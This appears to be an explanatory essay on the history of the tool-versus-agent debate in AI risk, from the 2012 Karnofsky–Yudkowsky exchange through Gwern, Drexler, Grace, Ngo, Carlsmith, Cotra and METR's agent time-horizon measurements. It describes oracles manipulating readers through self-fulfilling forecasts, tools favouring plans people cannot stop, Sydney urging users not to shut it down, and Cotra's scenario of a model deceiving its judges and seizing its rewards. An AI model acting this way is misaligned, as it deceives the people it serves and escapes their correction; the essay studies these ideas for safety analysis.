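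The nearest thing to an argument that Karnofsky found was Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), which says that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* summarises the reasoning. A system could believe very many things, and only a few of them are correct, so a system that arrives at the correct ones must have some method of selecting them, and that method is an optimisation process with correct belief as its goal. Karnofsky found Yudkowsky's passage vague. He objected that ordinary software also selects good answers from a great many bad ones, without pursuing anything beyond the calculation.

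Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, read a draft of the critique. He commented that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or were mistakes that the institute had not answered "in clear argumentative writing", and he counted the complaint about tools among the mistakes. His comment supports the continuity claim because it shows that the institute's argument had a premise about agents in 2012, eleven years before Smith's essay, and that an outsider had already challenged it. It also weakens the claim because the institute had not yet defended the premise clearly in public.

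### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky (2012) answered a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, with contributions from Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman. He renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", which classified it as an oracle again.

He first argued that a planning oracle and an agent would be very similar internally. Both need a model of the world good enough to predict what plans will do, and both need to locate the user within that model. Building a safe oracle would therefore take mostly the same people and skills as building a safe agent, although he conceded that a system that never rewrites itself would save them some work. In this part of the reply he was defending the institute's choice of staff and research, and the argument doesn't by itself show that an oracle would be dangerous.

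The next part does try to show that. Yudkowsky went through the pseudocode and looked for steps that nobody knew how to carry out. Line 2, for example, considers every plan, and no computer can do that for hard problems. Even a route planner only looks at promising routes. Mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years to prove that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube, and they had to invent new algorithms to do it. A program that planned better than humanity would have to do original research of this kind and write its own code. The plans it found would then depend on how it searched, as well as on what the user wanted.

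Yudkowsky thought line 6 was no easier. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planning oracle might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could check that the protein would fold as predicted. If people demand plans they can understand, the program has to choose its explanations by predicting their effect on the reader, and he borrowed an example from a commenter to show what can go wrong.

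A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The oracle replies that there is no way to do it, that the patient will die soon, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast come true.

A program could arrive at this answer just by trying to be accurate. Suppose it picks the forecast *f* with the highest value of P(*f* comes true | the patient reads *f*). To use invented numbers, the patient would recover nine times out of ten if left alone, and reading "you will recover" doesn't change that, so that forecast scores 0.9. But a patient who reads "you will die soon" gives up, and dies 95 times out of 100. That forecast scores 0.95, so the program chooses it. The program has no wish to harm anyone, and all it does is print a sentence. A later proposal, the "counterfactual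 oracle", would choose its answer as if it expected nobody to read it. With these numbers it would compare 0.9 for recovery with 0.1 for death, and forecast recovery.

Commenters on Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, discussed the same hazard. One wrote that an accurate and powerful oracle would issue self-fulfilling prophecies without regard for human values, and might also influence which questions people asked it next, to get easier ones. Another objected that an oracle whose goal concerns only the present question has no reason to influence later ones. A third suggested that many copies of the same oracle might still coordinate to make one another's predictions come true.

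The cheapest-cure example doesn't quite apply to Karnofsky's pseudocode. His loop scores plans, and a separate procedure, `report`, displays the highest-scoring one. The program could choose the bleak forecast only if it also scored its possible reports by what happens after somebody reads them. Karnofsky made this separation explicit in the comments, where he specified a fixed display procedure with no utility function. The central question in the exchange is whether anyone could write such a procedure for a planner much smarter than people.

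Yudkowsky and Karnofsky debated AI that only answers questions, using as their example AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximiser. Karnofsky suggested computing AIXI's plan, printing it in readable form, letting people ask about its effects, and carrying it out by other means only after it looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI contains nothing readable to print, because its plans are strings of raw output. He said it predicts its next input by combining an enormous number of programs, and nobody knows what the parts of those programs stand for.

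Yudkowsky added that describing a plan's effects is hard even when the plan is readable, because every plan has too many effects to list. A plan to free up computer storage might work by overwriting everyone's music, and a program with no information that people value music might leave that out of its description.

Karnofsky replied that software developers deal with this all the time. He could read the map that Google Maps produced, even though he couldn't make sense of a dump of its internal calculations. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to be a guide. The entry that won a million-dollar prize for predicting which films Netflix customers would like was a blend of 107 algorithms, and he doubted that its makers could explain why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that they could, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

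The third part of the reply addressed the charge that tool AI had been neglected. Yudkowsky listed eminent people who had thought about the future of AI, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, and said that tool AI had not been the obvious solution to any of them. The leading textbook's three and a half pages on the risks of AI did not mention tool AI either. One reader answered that Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, both well known in the field, considered it the most likely approach. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that nearly all software makes suggestions and leaves people to act on them. Yudkowsky gave the counterexamples of factory robots and trading programs, which act without human approval. He ended by arguing that choosing between such designs is a job for full-time specialists.

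None of this shows how much safer a tool would be. A comment on Karnofsky's critique, apparently by Yudkowsky, comes closer. A reader had paraphrased the institute's view as saying that nobody could distinguish a sufficiently advanced tool from an agent. The commenter rejected that paraphrase and did not mean to "completely deny the existence of a safety differential". He claimed that when an advanced AI goes wrong, it hardly matters whether its makers intended it as a tool or an agent, and that calling it a tool does little to make the mathematics easier to get right.

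### Did he answer a different proposal?

One reader wrote that Karnofsky had pointed to a wide range of possible AIs and that Yudkowsky had shown only that some extreme ones were dangerous. Google Maps, for example, has no model of its user and can't manipulate anyone. If Yudkowsky's objection applied to tools in general, the reader argued, he should have been able to describe how the Google Maps algorithm could threaten somebody. The reader also dismissed the list of eminent people who hadn't thought of Karnofsky's idea, because most AI researchers hadn't thought of the institute's own approach either, but it pursued that approach anyway.

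Another reader replied that the discussion was about general AI, which Google Maps is not. That is right, since Karnofsky wrote about a "tool-AGI" and expected it to be extraordinarily useful. But the complaint does point to an omission in Yudkowsky's reply. His example was a planning oracle that cures cancer and out-strategises any human, and he gave no way to tell how capable a system has to be before its answers become dangerous. A third reader remarked that there is a large gap between "interestingly powerful" and superhuman. The chatbots that Smith wrote about in 2023 were between those two levels.

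### Which is safest?

Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher and mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared tools, agents and oracles in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He judged that a superintelligent tool would be slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much", and that an oracle was more sensible to work on.

Armstrong imagined asking a tool, meaning an AI that only answers questions, how to prevent human suffering. One efficient way is to kill everybody. An agent would carry out that plan, while a tool would only list it, where people could see it and reject it. But he pointed out that a detailed plan would consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory and sending a certain email to a politician, and nobody could tell from those steps that everybody would die. People would have to rely on the tool's summary, so nearly all of the safety problem becomes the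 problem of defining a good summary.

Suppose the designers define a good summary as one that people in the future will agree was good. The top plan might then be to alter everyone's brain so that they agree. If the designers try to write an objective standard instead, they may leave out something that matters, such as human autonomy. He thinks the standard for summaries plays the role that a utility function plays in an agent, and is about as hard to get right.

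Armstrong found one advantage in leaving the acting to people: they would stop carrying out a plan that began with killing Abdul and then Beatrice. But a tool that takes this into account will rank such plans low because they fail, and will favor plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. It will also tend to favor plans in which people keep consulting it, even if it has no desire to be used, because its help makes most plans work better.

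The argument depends on how line 4 of the pseudocode scores plans. If the score includes how people will react to the plan, Armstrong's tool behaves much like a manipulator. A tool that scores only a plan's physical result, assuming somebody carries it out, is less likely to favour seductive plans. Armstrong's readers disagreed over which kind of tool Karnofsky had meant. One suspected that Karnofsky was imagining something more transparent and much less powerful.

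Another reader proposed an oracle for mathematics. It would receive some axioms and a statement, and its utility would be 1/*T*, where *T* is the time it takes to produce a correct proof or disproof. People would reset it after every problem. Although it has a utility function and could even improve its own code, the reader thought it would be safe because it would know nothing outside mathematics. A commenter replied that it sounded more like a tool. Others pointed out that teaching an AI of this kind about physics and the Earth makes it more useful but also brings back the danger.

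In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), the paper whose assumptions Karnofsky had criticised, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle. These included physical confinement, rules about which questions are safe to ask, and "utility indifference", which means designing a system's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a particular event. They also considered how an oracle might persuade people to release it. They concluded that an oracle might well be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

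Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*. The chapter compares oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and wait for the next one, and "sovereigns", which have an open-ended mandate to act in the world. Tallinn had passed this classification on to Karnofsky in May 2011, while Bostrom was still preparing the book. The published chapter also discusses tools.

Bostrom found oracles attractive because people can confine them and shape their goals at the same time. He warned that an oracle could give whoever controls it enormous power and would do little to stop them from using it foolishly. Yudkowsky said in 2012 that Bostrom viewed oracles much more favourably than he did.

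Bostrom was less hopeful about tools. Ordinary software is safe partly because programmers understand the steps it takes, but software that solves problems its programmers can't solve has to search for solutions. The search can find something that satisfies the formal criterion in a way nobody intended. He cited an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It produced a makeshift radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. A powerful enough search might also plan how to conduct itself, for instance by getting more computing power, and then the supposed tool would contain something like an agent. Bostrom suggested it might be better to build an agent on purpose, so that people could at least see its goals. He left open which type would be safest overall.

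### What this does to the continuity claim

Proponents knew in 2012, more than a decade before chatbots appeared, that an AI might answer questions instead of acting, and they wrote about it at length.

But Yudkowsky, Armstrong and Bostrom all denied that taking away a superintelligence's ability to act would make it safe, and Armstrong thought it would hardly help. So the reply "we only ever meant agents" is also inaccurate. Proponents who now call a system harmless because it only produces text depart from what these three wrote, unless they add that the system is also too weak to matter.

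They had three dangers in mind, only some of which require the machine to have goals. In the first, people misuse a correct answer or connect the system to something that acts, a danger that even Karnofsky accepted. In the second, the system chooses answers by their effects on the reader, as in the cheapest-cure example. In the third, the system seizes resources to work out its answer. This is instrumental convergence again, with a true answer as the final goal.

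The second and third dangers come from what this debate calls a consequentialist system, one that chooses its actions, including what text to print, by their expected effects on the world. The continuity claim would therefore be more accurate if it said the argument was about consequentialist systems, including some that can act only by printing text. This version fits Yudkowsky and Armstrong well. It is less convenient for a defender than "we meant agents", because nobody can tell whether a chatbot is such a system just from the fact that it only produces text.

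### Is a chatbot an oracle?

LessWrong's *Oracle AI* describes an oracle as a "super-intelligent system" designed only to answer questions, and credits the name to Bostrom. The chatbots of 2023 answered questions but were far from superintelligent, so the fact that they didn't manipulate anyone into disaster is little evidence of whether an oracle would.

Language models also worked differently from anything in the 2012 exchange. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and has no built-in loop that goes through plans, predicts the outcome of each and keeps the best. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, it doesn't display the scores behind a recommendation, and the reasons it gives for an answer need not be the ones that produced it. Yudkowsky had correctly warned Karnofsky that people can't simply ask a trained neural network why it classified something as it did.

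Karnofsky was also right to expect very useful software that answers questions with no evident drive to acquire computing hardware or influence its users' next question. Early chatbots were like that. They are a problem for Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. As his argument requires, something must select a few good settings of the network's weights from a vast number of bad ones, but the training procedure does this before anyone asks a question. The finished network can then answer without doing any search of its own. Yudkowsky could reply that he was talking about superintelligent answers, and that a network might have to search to give those. Hubinger and colleagues later described how training could produce a network that searches.

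RLHF, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, brings chatbots a little closer to what Armstrong feared. He warned against judging an answer by how people react to it, and RLHF scores answers using people's ratings. But Armstrong's tool predicts the reader's reaction each time it composes a summary, whereas RLHF adjusts the network towards answers that people liked in training. The result may be a network that pleases people out of habit, without planning to. A network that had learned to predict approval and aim for it would be much more like his tool, but it might not be possible to tell from a network's answers alone whether it was aiming for approval or had only the habit.

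The old discussions support the claim that a weak system with no evident plans was never the thing to fear, but not the idea that a question-answering AI would stay safe as it became more capable. Whether it would is still unresolved, and it matters to anyone who wants to build one, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who proposed a non-agentic AI in 2025. Tallinn's master program, which repeatedly queries an oracle for the next action and then carries it out, is close to the loop that now turns a language model into an agent.

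## Why did they expect tools to become agents, and were they right?

Karnofsky expected the first general AI to be a tool, but his critics doubted it would stay one. Changing one line of his pseudocode makes the program carry out its best plan instead of reporting it, and anyone who doesn't want to read each report has a reason to make that change.

People who doubted that AI would remain a tool made two claims that readers often confuse. The weaker claim is a forecast that people will build agents because agents are more useful. It could be true even if the most capable AI remains a tool for a long time. The stronger claim is that general ability requires agency, so nobody could build a machine that is good at nearly everything unless it also chose and carried out actions. The difference matters to the charge of moving the goalposts because a capable chatbot that does nothing between questions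 is a counterexample only to the stronger claim.

### The cost of keeping a person involved

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives the most detailed argument that tools would not last. Gwern published the essay in 2016 and has revised it since. Some passages were clearly added later, including a remark about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, so the current text is not always evidence of what he thought in 2016.

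He started with what customers want. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to arrive, preferably without driving. An investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about which stock to buy for the next few microseconds.

Gwern then applied Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. Suppose a program takes 60 seconds to propose a trade and a person takes 60 seconds to approve it. If engineers make the program ten times faster, a trade takes 66 seconds instead of 120, and even an instantaneous program couldn't get it below 60. In general, a person who accounts for a fraction *h* of the original time limits any speed-up to a factor of 1/*h*. Removing the person would have made the original process twice as fast, but once the program needs only 6 seconds, removing the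 person makes the process eleven times as fast.

So as the program improves, the owner gives up more by keeping the person. Gwern thought this could justify replacing people even with an AI that was worse in many respects, if it was much faster or cheaper.

A person's contribution can also shrink when speed isn't the issue. Gwern's example was advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used a program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to several programs and chose among their suggestions. By about 2007, he wrote, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People now mostly help by preparing openings.

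He expected the same of military drones. The US Air Force was struggling to find enough pilots to oversee them, and he thought it would not keep its promise to involve a human in every decision. In a November 2021 comment, he counted this as a successful prediction, writing that the Pentagon had softened its promise and that fully autonomous drones might already have killed people in Libya.

Gwern accepted that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, and insisted only that "the pressure will always be there". This makes the economic argument hard to refute, since a defender can blame regulation whenever agents fail to appear. But if companies were free to sell agents and customers still preferred tools, that would be evidence against him.

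### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's other argument, which he considered more important, was that agents would be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful. He offered a short proof. An agent can always decline to act, and then it is a tool. So the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, and better where acting helps.

The proof shows less than it seems to because it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. A company with a fixed budget might still be able to build a better tool than agent. Gwern noted that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and that a reader could accept the proof and still think the agent and the tool would end up equally intelligent.

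Most of the essay therefore gives examples of systems that learn better by making choices, such as choosing what data to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. With tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand. If it can choose the temperatures, it can test 500 degrees, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, which takes ten tests because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cited a theoretical result of this kind, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of *ε* falls from around 1/*ε* to around log(1/*ε*).

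Gwern found similar choices at every level of machine learning. A network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. The training procedure can choose how far to adjust the weights at each step, and another program can design the network. At the outermost level, the system can choose what to try in the world. Random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grip, so a program that only studied a record of them could hardly learn to grip, but a robot that tests its best attempt and then varies it can improve. AlphaGo reached roughly professional level by learning to predict moves from human Go games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

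But "agency" in this list covers many things that aren't agents in the broad sense used here. Chatbots use attention, which gives more weight to some parts of the input than others, but it doesn't make them keep working towards an outcome after they have replied. A program may try thousands of network designs and pick the best, and the result can still be an ordinary image classifier. Only the examples at the outermost level, such as the robot arm, clearly involve acting over many steps to bring something about, and even there the acting might stop when training does.

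Gwern also left open the possibility of a tool with general ability. He wrote that the best tool would be no more intelligent than the best agent, probably less, and possibly much less. Yudkowsky came closer to ruling out such a tool in 2008, when he remarked that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think.

### Services instead of an agent

Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought people could have nearly everything they wanted from advanced AI without a single powerful agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described a growing collection of AI services, such as one that translates, one that designs spacecraft, and others that develop new services. Together they could eventually do any task at a superhuman level, although no single system would do everything.

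Drexler's argument depends on separating the development of a system from its use. He assumes that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including the tasks that make up AI research, so progress could become very fast. Earlier writers had often imagined this as one machine rewriting itself. In Drexler's version, some programs produce better programs, and the finished products don't need to be able to change themselves.

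Translation was his example of a service that could be both superhuman and safe. A translation system would benefit from knowing history, psychology and chemistry, so it might know a great deal about the world. But its job ends when it returns the translated text. If engineers optimise it for quality and low cost, he argued, they remove any computation that doesn't help with translating. He therefore thought stronger optimisation for a limited task would make a system more narrowly focused, whereas others feared it would make the system more ambitious.

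Drexler also answered the argument about speed, by distinguishing between taking part in a process and guiding it. People can set the direction of fast research and monitor it without approving every step, and in a conflict they can leave quick tactical responses to machines while choosing the strategy at a human pace. In the trading example, a person could set limits each morning and leave the program to trade within them. This removes the 60-second delay, but it also means that the program is trading by itself.

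So Drexler did expect agents in the broad sense, including self-driving cars and many other "task-oriented" agents, which he counted as services. The practical incentives he called "surprisingly weak" were those for building one opaque system that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals. He still thought people would probably build such a system unless someone actively prevented it, because so many of them wanted to, and that good AI services would make it easier. He hoped that by then people would have other advanced systems to help them control it.

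The alignment researcher Rohin Shah took up the same question that month in a series of posts that includes *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). In the post before that one, he examined the reasons for expecting people to build goal-directed AI. He agreed that people have goals and will want help with them, but argued that this shows only that a person and an AI together will pursue a goal. A person could decide every morning what the AI should do, and the AI might never plan beyond the evening. Shah didn't claim that this would be safe, since a very capable system could do a lot of damage in a day.

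Shah was also cautious about reinforcement learning. In theory it trains a system to maximise long-run reward, but he wrote that the RL agents of the time mostly repeated behaviour that had worked before, within short episodes. Training an AI chief executive this way would mean letting it run companies from beginning to end, many times over. He still concluded that people would develop goal-directed systems by default, because it is easy to phrase what we want from AI as a goal, so he wanted researchers to look for alternatives.

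One alternative was a system that imitates people. Shah classed this as an agent that isn't goal-directed, because it would switch goals when the person it imitated did. A commenter objected that people pursue goals, so the imitator would have to do the same kind of reasoning to predict what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation. Much the same disagreement came up again over language models, which learn by imitating human text.

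### How much of an agent?

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, Katja Grace questioned the forecast on different grounds in her *Counterarguments* for AI Impacts. She agreed that a system that pursues goals is worth money, because without one, somebody has to work out how to achieve the objective and ask the AI for each piece of work. But she doubted that customers would pay for the extreme kind of goal pursuit that the risk argument relies on.

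Grace described a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, to a thermostat that also opens and closes the windows, all the way to a machine that builds a mining empire and influences your culture to keep your room at 68 degrees. She used the term "weak pseudo-agents" for systems that reliably make some outcome more likely but don't search for new and strange ways to achieve it. For example, a robot might tidy a house using a huge number of fixed reflexes, such as raising its hands to its waist when it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs. Those reflexes wouldn't lead it to improve itself.

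Grace reasoned that if utility maximisers are as dangerous as the risk argument implies, they should also cause their owners smaller problems long before they cause a catastrophe. Employers often prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who advances the company's success in unforeseen ways. The most profitable AI would then be one that gets most of what its user wants without too many side effects. Grace thought such an AI would probably still have more agency than is good for society, since some of the side effects would fall on other people.

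Grace also doubted Omohundro's expectation that a system would remove its own inconsistencies. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences still form a cycle. She guessed that most corrections would do better than this one, but she didn't think anyone had shown that they would together produce a sensible utility function.

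### Did general ability require agency?

GPT-4, released in March 2023, could write code and pass professional exams, but like earlier chatbots it responded only when a user sent a message. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, posted on 8 April, West (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether Karnofsky or his critics had been right.

JP Addison answered the next day that both had been fairly wrong. The systems were much more generally intelligent than Karnofsky's side would have predicted, but they were also "extremely non-agentic". "I would have expected agency to be necessary to get this much general capability," he wrote. After rereading Karnofsky, he thought Karnofsky had predicted the situation in 2023 well with his narrower point that AI need not be an agent. Addison still thought AI systems would probably become agents.

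Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to calling language models "extremely non-agentic". He wrote that language models predict people, and people are pretty agentic. Many users had found Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, trying to persuade them not to shut it down. Addison replied that the models were more agentic than a rock, but much less agentic than he would have expected from something that can pass the law school entrance exam. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, had apparently needed to coax GPT-4 into doing things that a system with even rudimentary agency should have done.

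Addison's reaction is good evidence that at least one person in this community had believed the stronger claim. He gave it up in public, and I think he was right to. GPT-4 acquired a wider range of abilities than any earlier AI by learning from a fixed body of text, without choosing its data or running experiments. So general ability doesn't require agency, unless the term means something well beyond what GPT-4 can do.

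A defender of Gwern's claim that systems learn better when they can try things could reply that the people who wrote the training text had already done the exploring, and that a model that learns only by predicting that text might stop improving somewhere near the best human work. AlphaGo had to play its own games to get further. Companies have since added RL with verifiable rewards, which lets a model learn from its own attempts, and got better mathematics and code than prediction alone had given them. That supports Gwern's claim, but it doesn't show that no tool could reach the same level, and a model trained on its own attempts may still only answer questions once training ends.

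Another defence is that the models contained more agency than they showed. In the later remark about GPT-3 in his essay, Gwern wrote that he had thought the danger of a tool planning for itself was mostly theoretical until he saw how well a model trained only to predict text could imitate agents. He went further in the November 2021 comment, writing that agency increasingly looked like a default property of any capable system, hard to keep out, much like security holes in software, rather than something engineers have to add by hand.

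This differs from the economic argument of 2016, in which people add agency to tools because it is profitable. Gwern acknowledged the change of emphasis, saying that his old rebuttal still basically stood but that he would now stress how blurred the line between tools and agents had become. He wrote this a year before ChatGPT, so he can't have been responding to the critics who came after it.

But imitating an agent is different from being one. GPT-3 can write a story in which a character plans a robbery without robbing anyone. And if a model contains agency whenever it can describe an agent, then almost any good language model does, and no observation of a chatbot could refute the claim that it contains agency. A testable version of the claim is that turning a good predictor into an agent takes little extra work. This already looked true in April 2023. RobertM, another reader who replied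 to West, remarked that even if a laboratory kept its model from acting, people on the internet would quickly connect it to the world themselves. Drexler came to a similar view in July 2023, writing that language models had made general agents easier to reach than he had believed, though he still thought AI services reduced the value of such agents.

### Did people build agents?

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied to West on 10 April 2023 that he thought AI was heading towards the kind of agents that Yudkowsky's institute had worried about, and that people would have to coordinate if they wanted to avoid building them. He said he would be "very wrong and very surprised" if the most general systems were still basically autocomplete in five years, unless this was because people had coordinated to slow down. By autocomplete he meant systems that could not take a long series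 of actions without a person or keep learning as they worked.

One LessWrong reader, commenting on *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing generative AI so early but thought Gwern was winning in the end. The reader wrote that people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could because there was so much money in it.

METR's measurements are the best record of what happened next. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to estimate the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this length at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released in August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Since 2024, the length had doubled about every 89 days. In *How fast is autonomous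 AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found a slower doubling time of a little over four months, using the task length at which METR's agents succeed 80% of the time.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) then added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so this figure is a lower limit and shouldn't be used to extend the trend line. In March, METR had corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Horizons measure how long a skilled person would need for a task, not how long the agent runs, and an agent fails half the tasks at its horizon. None of these caveats comes close to closing the gap between 3.5 minutes and 16 hours.

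The five years in Kokotajlo's prediction end in April 2028. He would be very wrong only if every part of his description held, and the leading systems already take long series of actions on their own, so his prediction will almost certainly avoid that outcome. Critics can fairly say that he also mentioned learning while working, which was still a weakness of language models at the end of 2025.

These figures show that agents work much better than they did, but the weaker claim is also that people will use them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year before. The share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%. So large companies are choosing agents, as Gwern predicted, but they may be doing so because they expect profits. He thought agents would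 win because companies using them would beat companies that use AI only for advice, and the survey doesn't show that happening.

People are also still involved in the process. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities". *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. This looks a good deal like Drexler's arrangement, in which people choose the direction and machines do more and more of the steps. It also looks like the middle period of advanced chess, when people still won games by choosing among the programs'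 moves. Gwern would expect the interventions to become a nuisance as the agents improve, and it is too early to tell whether he is right.

The forecast that people would build agents has come true, in the broad sense of "agent". Grace had sketched a possible future in which demand was mainly for systems like GPT, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That now looks wrong, because companies set out to build agents and found customers for them. Another of her sketches has held up better. In it, AI systems try to make money on the stock market or make Walmart profitable, and they plan and forecast as a businessperson would, but they don't try to take over the world to do it. She added that they would rarely do anything shocking, which is harder to maintain since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

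Her distinction matters because the argument from instrumental convergence applies to a system that ranks possible futures and looks for whatever will help, including things its users never considered. Being able to work for 16 hours is not enough. In a 2017 account by Nate Soares, a machine told to fill a cauldron goes to absurd lengths to make sure it is full. One of the LessWrong readers imagined giving the same task to a robot controlled by a language model, and expected it to use ordinary common sense and stop when asked, as ChatGPT does with most requests. Another reader answered that this would not matter if somebody trained a system that planned desperately for one simple thing.

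## From 2020 to 2023, did proponents say language models themselves would be dangerous?

After OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, anyone writing about AI risk could see that a network trained only to predict text could write essays and short programs. A proponent who warned in those years that such a model would become dangerous just by getting bigger, and later said that the worry had only ever been agents, would have changed their argument. Three of the most detailed arguments from the period don't fit that pattern, because they already made agency a condition of the danger before ChatGPT came out.

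### Arguments that needed an agent

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) what it takes for a machine to have goals of its own. He published this part of the report on 29 September, a few months after GPT-3 appeared. The report begins with the worry that people might build "autonomous artificially intelligent agents" that are much more intelligent than humans and have goals that conflict with human goals.

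Ngo found the usual definitions of agency unhelpful. For instance, almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, so calling a machine a utility maximiser does little to predict what it will do. He instead proposed six abilities that make a system goal-directed. Such a system understands that it is part of the world, considers many plans, and chooses among them by their outcomes. It also takes account of effects far away or far in the future, works as a whole towards one plan, and changes the plan when circumstances change. Each ability is a matter of degree. A satellite navigator has a little of the ability to choose plans by their outcomes, because it sends drivers around traffic jams, while a calculator probably has none of the six abilities.

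Twenty-six months before ChatGPT's release, Ngo could imagine language models improving, without gaining any of these abilities, until they answered questions that no human can. He compared such models, which would not be agents, to the human visual system, which does a lot of useful processing but doesn't pursue goals. He thought a system would become an agent only if its training selected for agency. He said this might happen because planning helps in complex environments and companies would want the most useful systems.

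Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the condition part of a formal argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The first of its six premises is that by 2070 people will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, a system with three properties. The system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. It does "agentic planning", which means that it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", using a model of the world. That model is good enough for the system to predict what gaining power over people would achieve.

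Carlsmith applied this definition to language models. If a system like GPT-3 writes an excellent business plan on request, that is not agentic planning, because the system isn't choosing its words to promote an objective. A system that can only answer questions could still qualify if it did choose its answers that way, and he warned that people might not be able to tell from GPT-3's output whether GPT-3 was doing so. His condition therefore concerns how a system selects its output, and it is close to the idea of a consequentialist system that applies to the 2012 debate about oracles.

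Carlsmith gave three reasons to expect such planners. They would be useful, building them might be the easiest way to automate many tasks, and planning might emerge as a by-product of training for something else. As an example of the third, he suggested that a sufficiently sophisticated network trained to predict text might start making plans internally, and that its designers might not be able to find out. So he thought text prediction alone could produce a dangerous system. But he gave the most weight to usefulness, and wrote that he would take substantial comfort from learning that planners weren't especially useful.

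Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 through all six steps, and raised this to more than 10% in May 2022. He gave no separate estimate for text predictors.

In a footnote, Carlsmith also answered a version of the charge that proponents had changed their argument. He cited three writers, including Ngo, who had suggested in 2019 that arguments for AI risk had "shifted" or "drifted". They wrote before GPT-3, so they can't have been objecting to a shift away from language models. Carlsmith agreed that some people's arguments had drifted. But for him and others he knew, the basic argument was still that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and with bad objectives they might have reason to disempower people. He didn't think this argument had ever depended on a sudden jump in AI's abilities, though some readers assumed it did.

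### Human feedback on many tasks

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, described in July 2022 how training could produce an agent of this kind. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra 2022) presents a scenario in which a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research on a computer. Magma first trains Alex to predict text, video and other data, and then to imitate what people do at a computer. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, such as proving theorems, writing software and giving business advice.

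During this last stage Alex works through long episodes. Training pushes it to maximise the total reward from each point to the end of the episode, *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where the *r*'s are the rewards at successive steps and *γ* is a number slightly below 1, so later rewards count slightly less. Some rewards come from human judges and some from automatic checks, such as the score in a game.

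The judges make mistakes. If they hold a false belief about 5 questions in every 100, a model that always tells the truth gets 95 marks, while a model that works out what the judges believe and tells them that gets 100. Cotra argued that training would therefore favour a model that understands its judges and deceives them when doing so raises its score. If Magma catches one kind of lie and penalises it, Alex may learn to tell only the lies that Magma can't catch.

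In the laboratory this does limited harm. Later, Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on real research, and people gradually lose track of what the copies are doing. Cotra thought Alex could then get more reward by taking control of the rewards than by pleasing people. Taking control would also help if Alex had some other goal.

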